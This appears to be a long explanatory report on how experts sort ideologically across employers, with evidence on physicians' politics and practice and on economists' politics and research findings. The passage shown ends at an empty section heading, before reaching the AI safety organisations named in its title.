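# Ideological sorting of experts across institutions: evidence from economics, climate science and public health, and what it implies for AI safety organisations

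## How experts come to be divided by workplace, and why it matters to outsiders

Experts with the same training often answer the same question differently depending on the kind of employer they work for, a difference known here as an affiliation effect. Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, reported that 80% of the occupational health scientists interviewed in American industry believed that cancer-causing chemicals have a harmless dose, compared with 37% of those in government. An affiliation effect can appear even if nobody is dishonest and no employer has changed anyone's mind, because people who already disagreed may have gone to work in different places.

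Sorting is the uneven spread of experts with different beliefs or values across employers, fields or groups, whatever the cause. According to a researcher in the Niskanen Center's *The politics of our jobs*, a workplace without sorting would have the same ratio of Democrats to Republicans as the surrounding population. American workplaces differ modestly from that benchmark. *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024) matched online résumés to voter records for 34.5 million people and found that a Democrat's or Republican's coworker was 10% more likely to share their party than expected from the local mix of parties. Among people with graduate degrees, the figure was 11.4%. These numbers give only a rough idea of how far ordinary hiring separates people, because party registration is a crude measure of what specialists believe about questions in their field.

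### How the division arises

Selection is sorting that arises because people choose, or are chosen by, institutions that fit the views they already hold. A scientist who thinks regulators are too cautious may not want to work for one, and the regulator's interviewers may not want the scientist. Or neither side may care about the other's views, and the agency may just recruit from two or three university departments where most people happen to think alike. Chinoy and Koenen could not say how much each of these contributes, but they did measure workers' preferences. In survey experiments, the median Democrat or Republican would give up about 3% of annual pay for a similar job that suited their politics. Many people cared much less than that, which keeps workplaces mixed, because someone who puts salary first will take the better offer even if their new colleagues vote the other way.

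Influence occurs when an institution changes a person's views after they join it. Chinoy and Koenen used the timing of job changes to attribute about 22% of the link between a worker's party and their workplace's party to influence, and the rest to selection. People who had already registered as Democrats or Republicans showed no detectable change. Research on physicians who move between practices examines workplace influence within one profession. Technical opinions may well be easier to shift than party loyalty, since colleagues supply data and arguments as well as company, but the result on party registration cannot show whether they are.

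Some institutions also sort experts by appointment, when an authority picks the members of a panel or agency for their views. In the United States, more than 75,000 outside experts sit on over a thousand committees that advise federal agencies, according to *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020). The law requires these committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view, but Feinstein and Hemel argue that their membership "ebbs and flows with the political tides", while career civil servants stay on from one presidency to the next. According to an account of the study in The Regulatory Review, committee members need periodic reappointment, and agency heads may dismiss them at will. New administrations use that freedom to bring in allies, above all at agencies whose permanent staff lean the other way. Appointment can therefore change the balance of a panel in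 weeks, without any change in the profession its members come from.

Attrition, the departure of members whose views no longer fit, works more slowly and leaves the remaining group more uniform. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider made it part of a general theory of organisations in 1987. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises the theory as a cycle in which an organisation attracts people like its members, selects the most similar among them, and loses those who don't fit. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers' personalities differed between organisations. That fits the theory, but the study compared personalities rather than beliefs, and it cannot show which step of the cycle produced the differences. More direct evidence comes from a 2018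 study by Bermiss and McDonald, cited by Chinoy and Koenen, which found that investment professionals whose politics clashed with their workplace were more likely to leave. Attrition also matters to outsiders because the people who could have described the internal disagreement have left.

### When only the public statements differ

Two institutions can sound opposed while their members believe much the same things. This can happen through selective expression, a gap between what an institution's members believe and what they or the institution say in public. The economist Timur Kuran studied the individual version under the name preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes its definition as selecting a public preference that differs from one's private preference. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* describes research by Luca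 Braghieri in which concern for social image made public statements of political views up to 50% less informative.

An institution can produce the same effect without pressuring anyone, through its choice of what to publish. Suppose two institutes each employ ten people, five worried about some hazard and five not. One institute puts only its worried staff in front of journalists, and the other puts forward only its unworried staff. Newspaper readers will conclude that the two have hired from opposite camps, although both staffs have the same mix of views and there is no sorting to explain. An anonymous survey of all twenty people would correct the mistake, but reading more of the institutes' publications would not.

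### Ideology, technical priors and money

The routes describe how people with different views come to work in different places. Writers on expert disagreement tend not to distinguish between political ideology, technical belief and money when they discuss the separate questions of what those views are about and what sustains them.

Political ideology is a set of views about how society should be run, such as how far governments should restrain business. A prior is what a person believed about a question before seeing the evidence at hand, and a technical prior is one about how some part of the world works, such as whether the body repairs the damage from small doses of a chemical. Two people with the same politics can have different technical priors because they trained in different decades or disciplines. Money means salaries, grants and the employer's stake in the answer. It can work through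 several of the routes already described. A company may pay to hire people who already agree with it, gradually persuade its staff, or reward them for keeping quiet.

People understandably confuse the influence of politics, training and employment on experts' views, because all three often act on the same person. A company toxicologist who doubts the case for a regulation may also vote for the party that opposes regulation, have learned in graduate school that small doses do no harm, and be paid by the firm that makes the product. Any one of these would explain the doubt. In Lynn's interviews, the belief that small doses are harmless was associated with both conservative politics and employment in industry, and among academics it was more common in the older generation. Observers usually blame whichever influence they know about, such as money if they know only the expert's employer or ideology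 if they know only the expert's voting record.

Researchers' politics may also affect their technical judgement through the many small choices that an analysis requires. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had first stated whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support, and combinations of five research design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in findings between the two sides.

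That result is disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced it to a coding error that effectively dropped 80 estimates by four teams, and found no statistically significant link after restoring them. Borjas and Breznau, who reported the original result, rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). Few of the teams opposed immigration, so a handful can decide the outcome. The original analysis also showed a large gap only after adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, and so for their technical training. Even with identical data and a recorded political opinion for every researcher, it was hard to separate the effects of training and ideology, and outsiders comparing two institutions have much less information.

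### Actual and perceived consensus

Actual consensus is the share of all relevant experts who hold a view, and perceived consensus is an outsider's estimate of that share. The two can differ widely. The *Consensus Handbook*, a guide to communicating scientific agreement on climate change, reports that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the public's average guess is about 67%. Sorting alone can create such a gap, as the example of a small invented profession will show.

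Suppose 100 experts estimate some risk, and each gives a different whole number from 1% to 100%. Employer A hires only people whose estimate is above 60%, which gives it 40 experts. Employer B hires only people whose estimate is below 40%, which gives it 39. The remaining 21, with estimates from 40% to 60%, work for neither. An outsider wants to know whether experts think the risk is greater than 50%.

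| Whom the outsider consults | Answer to "is the risk above 50%?" | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A only | 40 of 40 say yes | 80.5% |
| Employer B only | 0 of 39 say yes | 20% |
| Both, counting each employer once | 1 yes, 1 no | about 50% |
| All 100 experts | 50 say yes, 50 say no | 50.5% |

Everyone within each employer agrees, though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who asks one employer hears complete agreement on a view that depends on which employer they asked. An outsider who counts employers sees an even split, which happens to be correct on this question but still suggests two hostile camps with averages 60 points apart. A survey of all 100 experts would find a continuous range of opinion rather than two camps, with a fifth of the profession in a middle that neither employer represents. It would also show agreement that the dispute hides, since 91 of the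 100 put the risk at 10% or more, including 30 of the 39 at Employer B.

Counting employers gave the correct answer only because the numbers were symmetrical. If 90 experts had estimates above 60% and ten had estimates below 40%, and each group had its own employer, the count would still be one against one, so sorting would make strong agreement look like an even split. If journalists knew only about the employer of the ten, experts would appear to the public to be unanimous in a view that nine in ten of them reject.

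How the experts came to be divided matters here too. If Employer A had instead hired 40 of the original 100 at random, and its staff had then persuaded one another until their average rose to 80.5%, it would look the same from outside. But a survey of all 100 would now give an average of 62.5%, because it would count the employer's influence as 40 separate judgements. Even a perfect survey shows what experts believe, but not how many of them reached that belief independently.

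### Why outsiders do not correct for it

A careful reader could allow for all this, but experiments suggest that many do not. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, drawn randomly from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others to make three if too few agreed, and hid the rest. Participants knew this rule. Someone who guessed "above" and saw 130, 110, 130 and 150 could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so about 70 each, which makes the best estimate 110. A substantial fraction of participants instead averaged only the visible numbers, which in this example gives 130. When Enke reminded people to think about the numbers they could not see, the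 error shrank by about half, so for many people the missing numbers had not come to mind. A person who asks one employer for the expert view is in much the same position, but usually has not been told the hiring rule.

Outsiders who hear from both sides can instead underestimate how much the experts agree. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a table with the exact number of experts on each side of a question, using film critics in some studies and economists in others. Some participants also read one comment from each side and knew how Koehler had picked the comments. Even with the full count in front of them, they perceived less agreement overall than participants who saw only the table, and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. On the economic questions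 where the experts largely agreed, they were also less likely to think the agreement strong enough to guide government policy.

The evidence that people overlook copying is weaker. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found that participants were as confident in a conclusion when several reports had taken it from a single source as when it rested on independent sources. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the finding, in 2023, which failed.

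### Three questions for each case

Differences between workplaces do not show which experts are right. In the example, the staff of Employer A would be closer to the truth if the risk were 75%, even though their employer chose them for their answer, and the staff of Employer B would be closer if it were 15%. The 21 experts whom nobody hired, whose views lie in the middle, are not necessarily right either. A difference between workplaces is a reason to look at the evidence behind each view and to be careful about judging a view by how many experts hold it.

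The eight cases from economics, climate science and public health raise the same three questions:

1. How did the experts come to be divided? Evidence about timing is the most useful kind here, because views that a person held before joining an institution cannot be the institution's doing.
2. How large was the difference? A wide gap can still leave a good deal of overlap. In Lynn's interviews more than a third of government scientists sided with the majority in industry.
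3. Which way did the division bend perceived consensus? It may have made agreement look stronger than it was, or weaker, and the answer can depend on which institutions an outsider happened to hear from.

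## Physicians who move to workplaces that share their politics

Most evidence about sorting shows where experts with different outlooks work at one point in time, but not how they got there. American physicians make a better starting point because public records let researchers follow the same doctors from job to job. Bonica, Rosenthal, Blackwood and Rothman (2020) used the National Provider Identifier directory, a national register of physicians, to track where doctors lived and worked over time. They matched the directory to records of political donations, estimated each donor's politics from those donations, and asked whether doctors who did not fit in politically were more likely to leave.

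In predominantly Republican areas, Democratic physicians were about twice as likely to relocate as Republican ones, while in Democratic areas Republicans were more likely to relocate. Physicians whose politics differed from their colleagues' were also more likely to change workplaces within the same area. If Democrats simply moved more often, they would also have left Democratic areas at a higher rate than Republicans, and they didn't. Moves within an area are better evidence about workplaces, because a doctor who joins a practice across town keeps the same schools and much the same surroundings. Still, physicians who differ from their colleagues in politics often differ in other ways, such as age or ideas about how to run a practice, and a directory does not record why anyone left.

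A twofold difference in departure rates can change a workforce a good deal. Suppose an area's doctors are 30% Democrats and 70% Republicans, newcomers fill vacancies in those same proportions, and Democrats leave at twice the Republican rate. Democrats then stay half as long as Republicans on average, which eventually halves the ratio of Democrats to Republicans from 3:7 to 3:14, so the Democratic share falls from 30% to about 18%. This happens even if no employer refuses to hire Democrats and no doctor changes their political views. The speed of the change depends on how often doctors move. If 3% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats left each year, half of that fall would take about 13 years.

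### Differences between specialties

Doctors also divide politically much earlier, when they choose a specialty. A New York Times analysis, republished by RealClearHealth as *Your Surgeon Is Probably Republican, Your Shrink Probably Dem* (2016), found that among physicians registered with a party, about two-thirds in surgery, anesthesiology and urology were Republicans, while more than two-thirds in psychiatry, pediatrics and infectious disease were Democrats. The data came from a sample of 34,532 physicians in 29 states, according to ENTtoday.

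Advisory Board's *Most docs are Dems* (2016) notes that pay is one possible explanation. The entry of women into medicine is another. Female physicians are more likely than male physicians to be Democrats, and they have clustered in fields such as pediatrics and psychiatry, according to the Times article reproduced at Portside. Age also matters. In Florida, 58% of practising physicians who graduated in 1960 were registered Republicans and 24% were Democrats, according to *Physician activism in American politics* (2019). Among 2012 graduates, 24% were Republicans and 41% were Democrats. Earlier work by Bonica and co-authors, described in The Bulwark, found that few physicians change party with age, so the gap is probably not due to doctors becoming more conservative as they get older.

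All of these explanations could hold even if no medical student chose surgery in order to work with Republicans. Someone may choose a specialty for its pay or hours and end up among people who vote the same way, much as economists with different views end up in different fields.

### Following people who change jobs

Physicians are a small group with unusual careers. Chinoy and Koenen, whose study of 34.5 million American workers supplied the benchmark for ordinary workplaces, used party registration instead of donations, so they could include people who never donate to a campaign. They started from public LinkedIn profiles and matched about 40% of them to a single voter by name, location and approximate year of birth. They then kept the voters in 30 states and the District of Columbia, where registration records a party.

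Chinoy and Koenen measured segregation with the overexposure ratio. For each Democrat or Republican, they divided the share of coworkers in the same party by the share expected if the employer had hired at random from the local population. They counted people as coworkers if they had the same employer in the same commuting zone, a group of counties that forms one labour market. If 40% of local workers are Democrats and 44% of a Democrat's coworkers are, the ratio is 1.10, which is also the average they found. By the same measure, workplaces are more segregated by party than by race (1.08) but less than by gender (1.15).

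Even a ratio as small as 1.10 can describe quite lopsided workplaces. If a workforce were split evenly between two parties, but every large employer had a two-to-one majority of one party or the other (roughly the imbalance in surgery or psychiatry), the ratio would be only 1.11. The minority at each employer would pull the average down because they meet fewer members of their own party than expected.

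Much of this segregation follows from earlier choices. When Chinoy and Koenen predicted each coworker's party from age, race, gender, education, occupation, industry and exact neighbourhood, the ratio fell to 1.037. These characteristics therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the excess. The rest could reflect a preference for particular employers, or background characteristics missing from the data.

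The researchers used the timing of job changes to separate influence from selection. Suppose two people leave workplace A for workplace B, one in 2015 and the other in 2017, and we observe their party registrations as of 2016. The 2017 mover has not yet worked at B, so any political resemblance to the staff there must come from selection. The 2015 mover already works at B, so the resemblance reflects both selection and influence. Subtracting the 2017 mover's resemblance from the 2015 mover's leaves the part due to influence.

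Chinoy and Koenen applied this to about 1.1 million people who changed jobs once between 2013 and 2021. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a person was to belong to a party in 2016 if everyone at their new workplace belonged to that party than if no one did.

| Party status in 2012 | Moved after 2016 (selection) | Moved before 2016 (selection and influence) | Difference (influence) | Influence as a share of the total |
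|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither Democrat nor Republican | 7.4 | 12.4 | 5.0 | 40% |
| Democrat or Republican | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 | none detectable |
| Everyone | 6.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 22% |

Even the 5-point effect is small for a comparison between two workplaces at opposite extremes. Among people who already had a party, the data rule out an effect as large as one point.

The subtraction works only if people do not change party in anticipation of a new job, and if early and late movers are equally inclined to choose workplaces that suit them. Chinoy and Koenen checked this by plotting the results by year of move. Among people without a party, the resemblance was high for those who moved before 2016, and lower and fairly steady for those who moved from 2018 onwards. People who moved in 2017 did not fit this pattern, which may reflect anticipation or wrong dates on their profiles. Including them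 makes the estimate of influence slightly too low.

The method has two limitations for studying expert opinion. It would miss most slow persuasion, because it measures influence after one to three years in a job and people seldom change their party registration. It also counts the effects of everything about the job as influence, including the industry and any union, not only colleagues' opinions.

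In Chinoy and Koenen's survey experiments, the median respondent would give up about 3% of pay for a job that matched their politics, but some would give up much more. A quarter of Democrats would give up more than 6.0% of their salary for a job whose advertisement stressed liberal values, and a quarter of Republicans would give up more than 6.9% to avoid one. Workers in both parties would give up 8% to 10% to avoid a company that donated to the other side. A simple labour market model using these preferences produced about as much segregation as Chinoy and Koenen had observed, without assuming that employers discriminate.

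Conversion by colleagues is unlikely to explain politically uniform medical practices. Doctors who donate to parties are mostly committed partisans, and the workplace had no detectable effect on committed partisans. However, none of these studies measured influence on physicians directly.

### Why donors may not represent all physicians

Bonica and colleagues could estimate the politics only of doctors who made political donations, and few do in any one election. The Federal Election Commission's reporting rules apply only to donors who give $200 or more. According to The Daily Signal's *Do Doctors Lean Right or Left?* (2014), which discusses an earlier study of physicians' donations, 2.6% of active physicians contributed in the 1992 election cycle and 9.4% in 2012. Combining many elections captures more doctors, but still a minority.

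Political donors presumably care more about politics than their colleagues do, so they may be quicker to leave a place where they feel their politics don't fit. In partial support of this, Chinoy and Koenen found that donors in their sample were more segregated at work than average, and that the most conservative fifth of donors had an overexposure ratio of 1.21. The twofold difference in relocation is therefore probably too high for physicians in general, though the available data cannot show by how much.

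Donations can also give a misleading picture of a profession's politics. Earlier research based on donations placed lawyers near the middle, but Chinoy and Koenen found from registration data that they are distinctly Democratic. Among doctors, the Republican share of donations fell from almost 75% in the mid-1990s to about 50% in 2011–12, Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported. More doctors were giving by then, so part of the shift may reflect new donors rather than a change in the profession. The Florida registrations shifted in the same direction, so new donors are unlikely to account for all of it.

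### Whether politics affects medical judgement

Whether sorting by party matters to patients depends partly on whether Democratic and Republican physicians practise medicine differently. Hersh and Goldenberg (2016) tested this in *Democratic and Republican physicians provide different care on politicized health issues*. They linked more than 20,000 primary care physicians in 29 states to voter registrations, so they did not have to ask doctors about their politics. Infectious Disease News' *Physicians’ Political Beliefs May Impact Patient Care* (2016) reports that they invited 1,529 of these doctors to the study, that 20% responded, and that the analysis used between 231 and 233 of them.

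Each doctor read nine short vignettes about invented patients on a first visit. The patients were a man of 38 and a woman of 28 with no chronic illness. Doctors rated on a ten-point scale how serious each issue was and how likely they would be to respond in various ways. Alcohol, smoking, depression, obesity and riding a motorcycle without a helmet had no obvious party slant. NEJM Journal Watch lists the other four issues as marijuana, firearms in a home with small children, previous abortions and visits to sex workers.

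Republican and Democratic doctors differed greatly only on marijuana, firearms and abortion. Republicans were more concerned about marijuana and abortion, and Democrats about guns. On marijuana and guns, doctors of one party were between 47% and 66% more likely than those of the other to say they would give certain advice, depending on the advice, according to Associated Press' *Survey* (2016). Democrats were more likely to urge the man who owned guns not to keep them at home, and Republicans were more likely to ask how he stored them.

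Doctors of different parties may work in different practices and see different patients, which could produce different habits without any political cause. To account for this sorting, Hersh and Goldenberg deliberately included many Democrats and Republicans who shared a practice, and Hersh told Medical Economics that the differences showed up among these doctors too. The researchers also adjusted for the doctors' age, gender and religiosity.

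The survey was small and asked about hypothetical patients, and doctors may act differently with a real patient in a short appointment. Democrats were more likely to respond than Republicans, and the survey left out independents. With so few doctors in each party, it could easily have missed modest differences on obesity or alcohol, so the lack of a gap on those issues is weaker evidence than the large gaps on others. The politicised vignettes also mix medical and moral judgement, since two doctors can agree on every medical fact about abortion and still disagree about whether a patient's two abortions are a problem.

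*The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* (Levin, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that politics affects how doctors read research. The researchers analysed responses from 882 members of the public and, according to CIDRAP's *Political leaning influences doctors' beliefs about COVID treatments, study finds*, 410 critical care physicians. Partisans judged scientific evidence differently when it concerned ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that had become a political cause, than when the researchers did not name the treatment.

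Evidence from records of actual care is mixed. In a 2018 study summarised by Harvard Medical School, Anupam Jena and colleagues studied the care of nearly 1.5 million Medicare patients who died in hospital or soon after leaving it. Within the same hospital, doctors who donated to Democrats, Republicans or neither did not differ in their spending on dying patients, their use of intubation and feeding tubes, or their hospice referrals.

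*Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor's Office* (Gelfand, 2025) describes how Woojin Kim, an economist at Stanford, used donations to identify the party of about 309,000 physicians and compared what they billed Medicare. The two parties' doctors spent similar amounts per patient in 1999, but by 2019 Republicans were spending about 13% more. The gap was 6% among doctors of the same specialty who treated the same condition in the same place. Kim found that differences between patients mattered little, so the other half or so of the gap comes mostly from where doctors work and what they specialise in.

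These results may be compatible. A comparison within hospitals removes differences that arise because doctors of one party gather in hospitals with a particular style of care. Kim's gap also comes mostly from younger Republicans, so a comparison of all ages would dilute it. Recent Republican cohorts were more likely, for example, to prescribe chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life, when it seldom helps. Kim found no sign that Republicans responded more to financial incentives, and attributes the gap mainly to beliefs about appropriate care. As Kim told Gelfand, younger Democrats and Republicans have become more segregated in their medical schools, so their training may have shaped those beliefs.

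### What patients and the public hear

A patient who wants a second opinion on a politicised issue may ask another doctor in the same practice. If doctors with similar politics have gathered there, the two will agree more often than two doctors picked at random, and the patient will overestimate how much the profession agrees. The vignettes give no reason to expect much distortion on issues that don't divide doctors by party.

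The public hears from doctors mostly through medical associations, whose statements are far more politically uniform than their members. *Analysis of the Political Viewpoint of Policy Statements From Professional Medical Organizations* (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to classify 1,592 statements by six American organisations. About a third had a political leaning, and 97.5% of those leaned liberal. All 12 of the American College of Surgeons' statements with a political leaning were liberal, although about two-thirds of surgeons registered with a party were Republicans. This could be selective expression, with the college's leaders taking positions that many members reject, or surgeons of both parties may accept the medical case for policies that happen to be liberal. Only a survey of surgeons on those 12 positions would settle which explanation is right.

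## Academic economists: fields, departments and open letters

Economists put much more of their reasoning into print than physicians do, so researchers can look for signs of their politics in what they publish. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) trained a computer program to predict American economists' political leanings from the phrases in their academic papers. They then asked whether left-leaning and right-leaning economists worked in different fields and reported different results.

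Economics suits this kind of study because it has enough Republicans to compare with Democrats. Research on voter registration in California, which Jelveh and colleagues cite, found 2.8 Democrats for every Republican among academic economists, compared with 44 in sociology.

### Predicting politics from phrases

To identify economists' political leanings, Jelveh and colleagues first matched more than 53,000 names from the directories of the American Economic Association, the main professional society for economists in the United States, to federal campaign donations and to signatures on 35 petitions. Economists counted as left-leaning if they gave more often to Democrats, signed more left-leaning petitions, or did both. The same rule in reverse identified right-leaning economists. Of the 238 who had both donated and signed, 164 leaned left on both measures, 73 leaned right on both, and none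 leaned in opposite directions.

This gave 2,471 economists who had a known leaning and had written work in a collection of about 80,000 articles and working papers. The left-leaning ones more often used phrases such as "child care", "food stamps" and "minimum wage", while the right-leaning ones more often used "stock returns", "property rights" and "median voter". These phrases are names of subjects rather than political slogans, so the difference may only reflect that left-leaning economists tend to study welfare programmes and right-leaning ones tend to study finance.

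The researchers let the political meaning of each phrase vary by topic, to see whether politics also shows within a subject. "Transaction cost", for example, was a sign of right-leaning politics in papers on labour discrimination and of left-leaning politics in papers on macroeconomic policy.

They tested the program on economists whose papers it had not been trained on. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist chosen at random, it placed the right-leaning one further to the right 69% of the time without the adjustment for topics, and up to 72% of the time with it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adjustment slightly improved prediction, whereas it should have made prediction harder if politics affected only the choice of subject.

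A program that gets nearly three in ten pairs wrong is a poor guide to any one economist's politics, though it can still reveal differences between large groups. It was also trained to tell left from right using the minority of economists who donate or sign petitions, and they, as with the physicians, are probably more partisan than their colleagues.

### Fields and departments

Jelveh and colleagues gave each economist a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and compared the scores with the CVs of economists at 25 leading departments and ten business schools in 2011. Economists in finance, macroeconomics and industrial organisation (the study of firms and their markets) were to the right of the average. Labour economists were well to the left, and economic historians and international trade economists leaned little either way. Business school professors were further right than professors in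 economics departments.

Economists who had trained or worked at "freshwater" universities near the Great Lakes, such as Chicago, also had more right-leaning scores, and those with connections to "saltwater" universities on the coasts, such as Harvard and MIT, had more left-leaning ones. The nicknames date from disputes in the 1970s, when freshwater economists had more faith in free markets and saltwater economists saw more need for government intervention.

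Some of the difference between fields could come from the method. A finance professor with no interest in politics may look right-leaning just for writing about stock returns. Adjusting for topic reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Economists' scores from the first half of their papers closely resembled their scores from the second half. This is evidence against the idea that the division arose because fields or departments slowly changed economists' views over their careers. It is weaker evidence about the influence of graduate school, which comes before most of the papers. Jelveh and colleagues write that finance and business schools "attract (or influence)" more conservative economists, which allows for both selection and influence.

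### From political leaning to tax rates

Many policy disputes in economics depend on an elasticity, which measures how strongly one quantity responds to another as a ratio of percentage changes. If the top rate of income tax rises from 50% to 55%, high earners keep 45 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 10% less. If they respond by reporting 3% less income, the elasticity of taxable income is 0.3. The higher this elasticity, the weaker the case for high tax rates, because a tax rise then shrinks taxable income more.

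Jelveh and colleagues collected 237 estimates of elasticities and similar quantities from published research reviews on subjects such as labour supply, minimum wages, job training and the gender pay gap. Within each subject, they ranked the estimates from most supportive of government intervention to most supportive of free markets. Authors with more right-leaning scores tended to report estimates nearer the free-market end.

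To show what this could mean for policy, they used a standard formula in which the best top tax rate is 1/(1 + 1.5*e*), where *e* is the elasticity of taxable income. The average elasticity in their example is 0.31, which gives a rate of 68%. The table shows how the recommended rate changes along their fitted line. The row for a score of 0 is not in their paper but follows from the same figures.

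| Authors' political score | Elasticity on the fitted line | Recommended top tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.55 (furthest left in this literature) | 0.20 | 77% |
| −0.26 (average in this literature) | 0.31 | 68% |
| 0 (midpoint of the scale) | 0.41 | 62% |
| 0.09 (furthest right in this literature) | 0.44 | 60% |

Sorting by field therefore matters even to a reader who averages every study. People who estimate this elasticity lean left, and the average of their work supports a top tax rate about six points higher than the line would give for authors at the political midpoint. This comparison assumes politics causes the difference in estimates, and the midpoint isn't necessarily nearer the truth.

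In the December 2022 draft of *Political Language in Economics* (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2022), the rates at the two extremes were 84% and 58%, a gap of 26 points, compared with 17 in the published article. Both versions state in their introductions that economists show "substantial sorting" by field and department. The published evidence for departments is weaker than that phrase suggests. It compares broad groups of universities, and membership of a top-five department had no detectable relationship with politics.

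### Whether politics causes the difference

Several checks support a real link between politics and results. Authors' scores were unrelated to estimates with no obvious political meaning, such as the value of a recreational area. Scores based only on economists' early papers still predicted their estimates, so the link is probably not due to economists changing their politics after seeing their own results. The researchers also ran the analysis in 324 ways, and the relationship had the expected direction in 93% of them.

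But it was both in that direction and statistically significant on its own in only 29%. When Jelveh and colleagues included only economists with recorded donations or signatures, they had 46 estimates left, and the relationship was weaker and no longer significant. They later write that it stays significant in this sample, which contradicts their results table. The case therefore depends heavily on the program's predictions.

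The researchers also considered whether journal editors might be responsible, by favouring papers that suit their politics. Left-leaning editors tend to work at left-leaning journals, but an earlier version of the paper found that editors' politics had little further relationship with what a journal published after accounting for the journal's usual leaning. Editors and authors may both have sorted into journals that match their politics, or authors may adapt their language to the journal.

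Jelveh and colleagues tentatively favour the explanation that economists' political preferences affect their findings, "consciously or not", but they could not rule out technical priors as an alternative explanation. An economist who expects people to respond strongly to taxes may reasonably choose methods suited to detecting a strong response, and may hold conservative views for the same reason.

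### A panel that mostly agrees

Polls of leading economists give a very different impression. Since 2011 the University of Chicago's business school has regularly put statements about policy to a panel of professors (initially 41) from seven leading economics departments. Panellists agree, disagree or say they are uncertain, and the school publishes each answer under the panellist's name. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the answers to the first 80 questions. Only 6% of answers opposed the majority view, and on 32 questions nobody opposed it.

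Gordon and Dahl's summary for general readers, *Views among economists*, describes this as an average consensus of 94%, but that figure counts everyone who was uncertain as part of the consensus. One question asked whether new policies of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would raise growth by at least 1% in 2012. Of the panel, 54% disagreed and 41% were uncertain, and Gordon and Dahl counted this as full consensus because nobody agreed. Across all the questions, about a quarter of answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion", and 30% differed from the most common answer. The panel shows that leading economists seldom contradict one another, but not that they nearly all hold the same view.

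Agreement was strongest on well-studied questions. Questions with a large academic literature drew 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers and 8 points fewer opposing ones than questions with none. One would expect this if priors matter mainly where evidence is scarce. However, the result depends on Gordon and Dahl's own judgement of which literatures were large.

They then looked for rival camps by searching for groups of panellists who answered alike, but found only three or four individuals who differed from everyone else, and from one another. Next they took questions on which free-market economists might be expected to differ from the rest, labelled one answer to each as the free-market answer, and checked whether some panellists chose it unusually often. The differences between panellists were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.70, meaning that chance alone would produce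 differences at least this large about 70% of the time). Colleagues in the same department were no more likely to agree with each other than with other panellists.

### Left and right without camps

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, thought that Gordon and Dahl had looked for the wrong pattern. Opinions can line up from left to right without forming separate groups, just as taller people tend to have larger feet without falling into two distinct sizes. A search for groups can easily miss this kind of alignment.

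By then the panel had answered nearly 200 questions, and 47 members had answered enough of them to be included. Van Gunten and colleagues used principal components analysis to find the single scale that explained the most variation in the answers. The scale ran from support for free markets to support for intervention. Economists who favoured a higher minimum wage also tended to approve of the 2009 economic stimulus and to doubt that school vouchers improve education. The scale explained only 10% to 12% of the variation, but when the researchers randomly shuffled the answers 1,000 times, they never found one that explained as much.

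Panellists employed at Chicago, Stanford and Yale, which Van Gunten and colleagues grouped as freshwater, were more favourable to markets than those at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. Panellists who had served Republican administrations or worked with right-leaning think tanks were also more favourable to markets. Many others, including people from both groups of universities, held views in between. Panellists' views did not differ detectably by where they had trained, which the researchers interpret as a sign of selection, with departments hiring like-minded people. But influence from current colleagues would produce the same pattern, and a sample of 47 could easily miss an effect of training.

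Jelveh and colleagues also found a left-right pattern in the panel. Economists with more right-leaning scores were more likely to give the answers that Gordon and Dahl had labelled free-market. Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, later found the same kind of alignment, along with moderately high agreement, in representative surveys of economists. Gordon and Dahl's finding that the panel has no separate camps has held up, but these results contradict their broader conclusion that it has no liberal-conservative divide.

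How much economists agree overall also depends on what the panel's organisers ask. Van Gunten and colleagues point to "softball" questions with textbook answers, such as whether anyone can predict the stock market. On the harder question of the minimum wage, 49.3% of economics professors in another survey opposed an increase, according to Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*. Democratic and Republican voters in that survey gave quite different answers to many questions.

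An outsider can therefore learn most from the panel by looking up a particular question and counting the uncertain answers separately. Averages over all the questions are much less useful. Every panellist is a professor at one of a few elite universities, so the panel cannot show how their views compare with those of economists in companies, government or think tanks.

### The effect of a name

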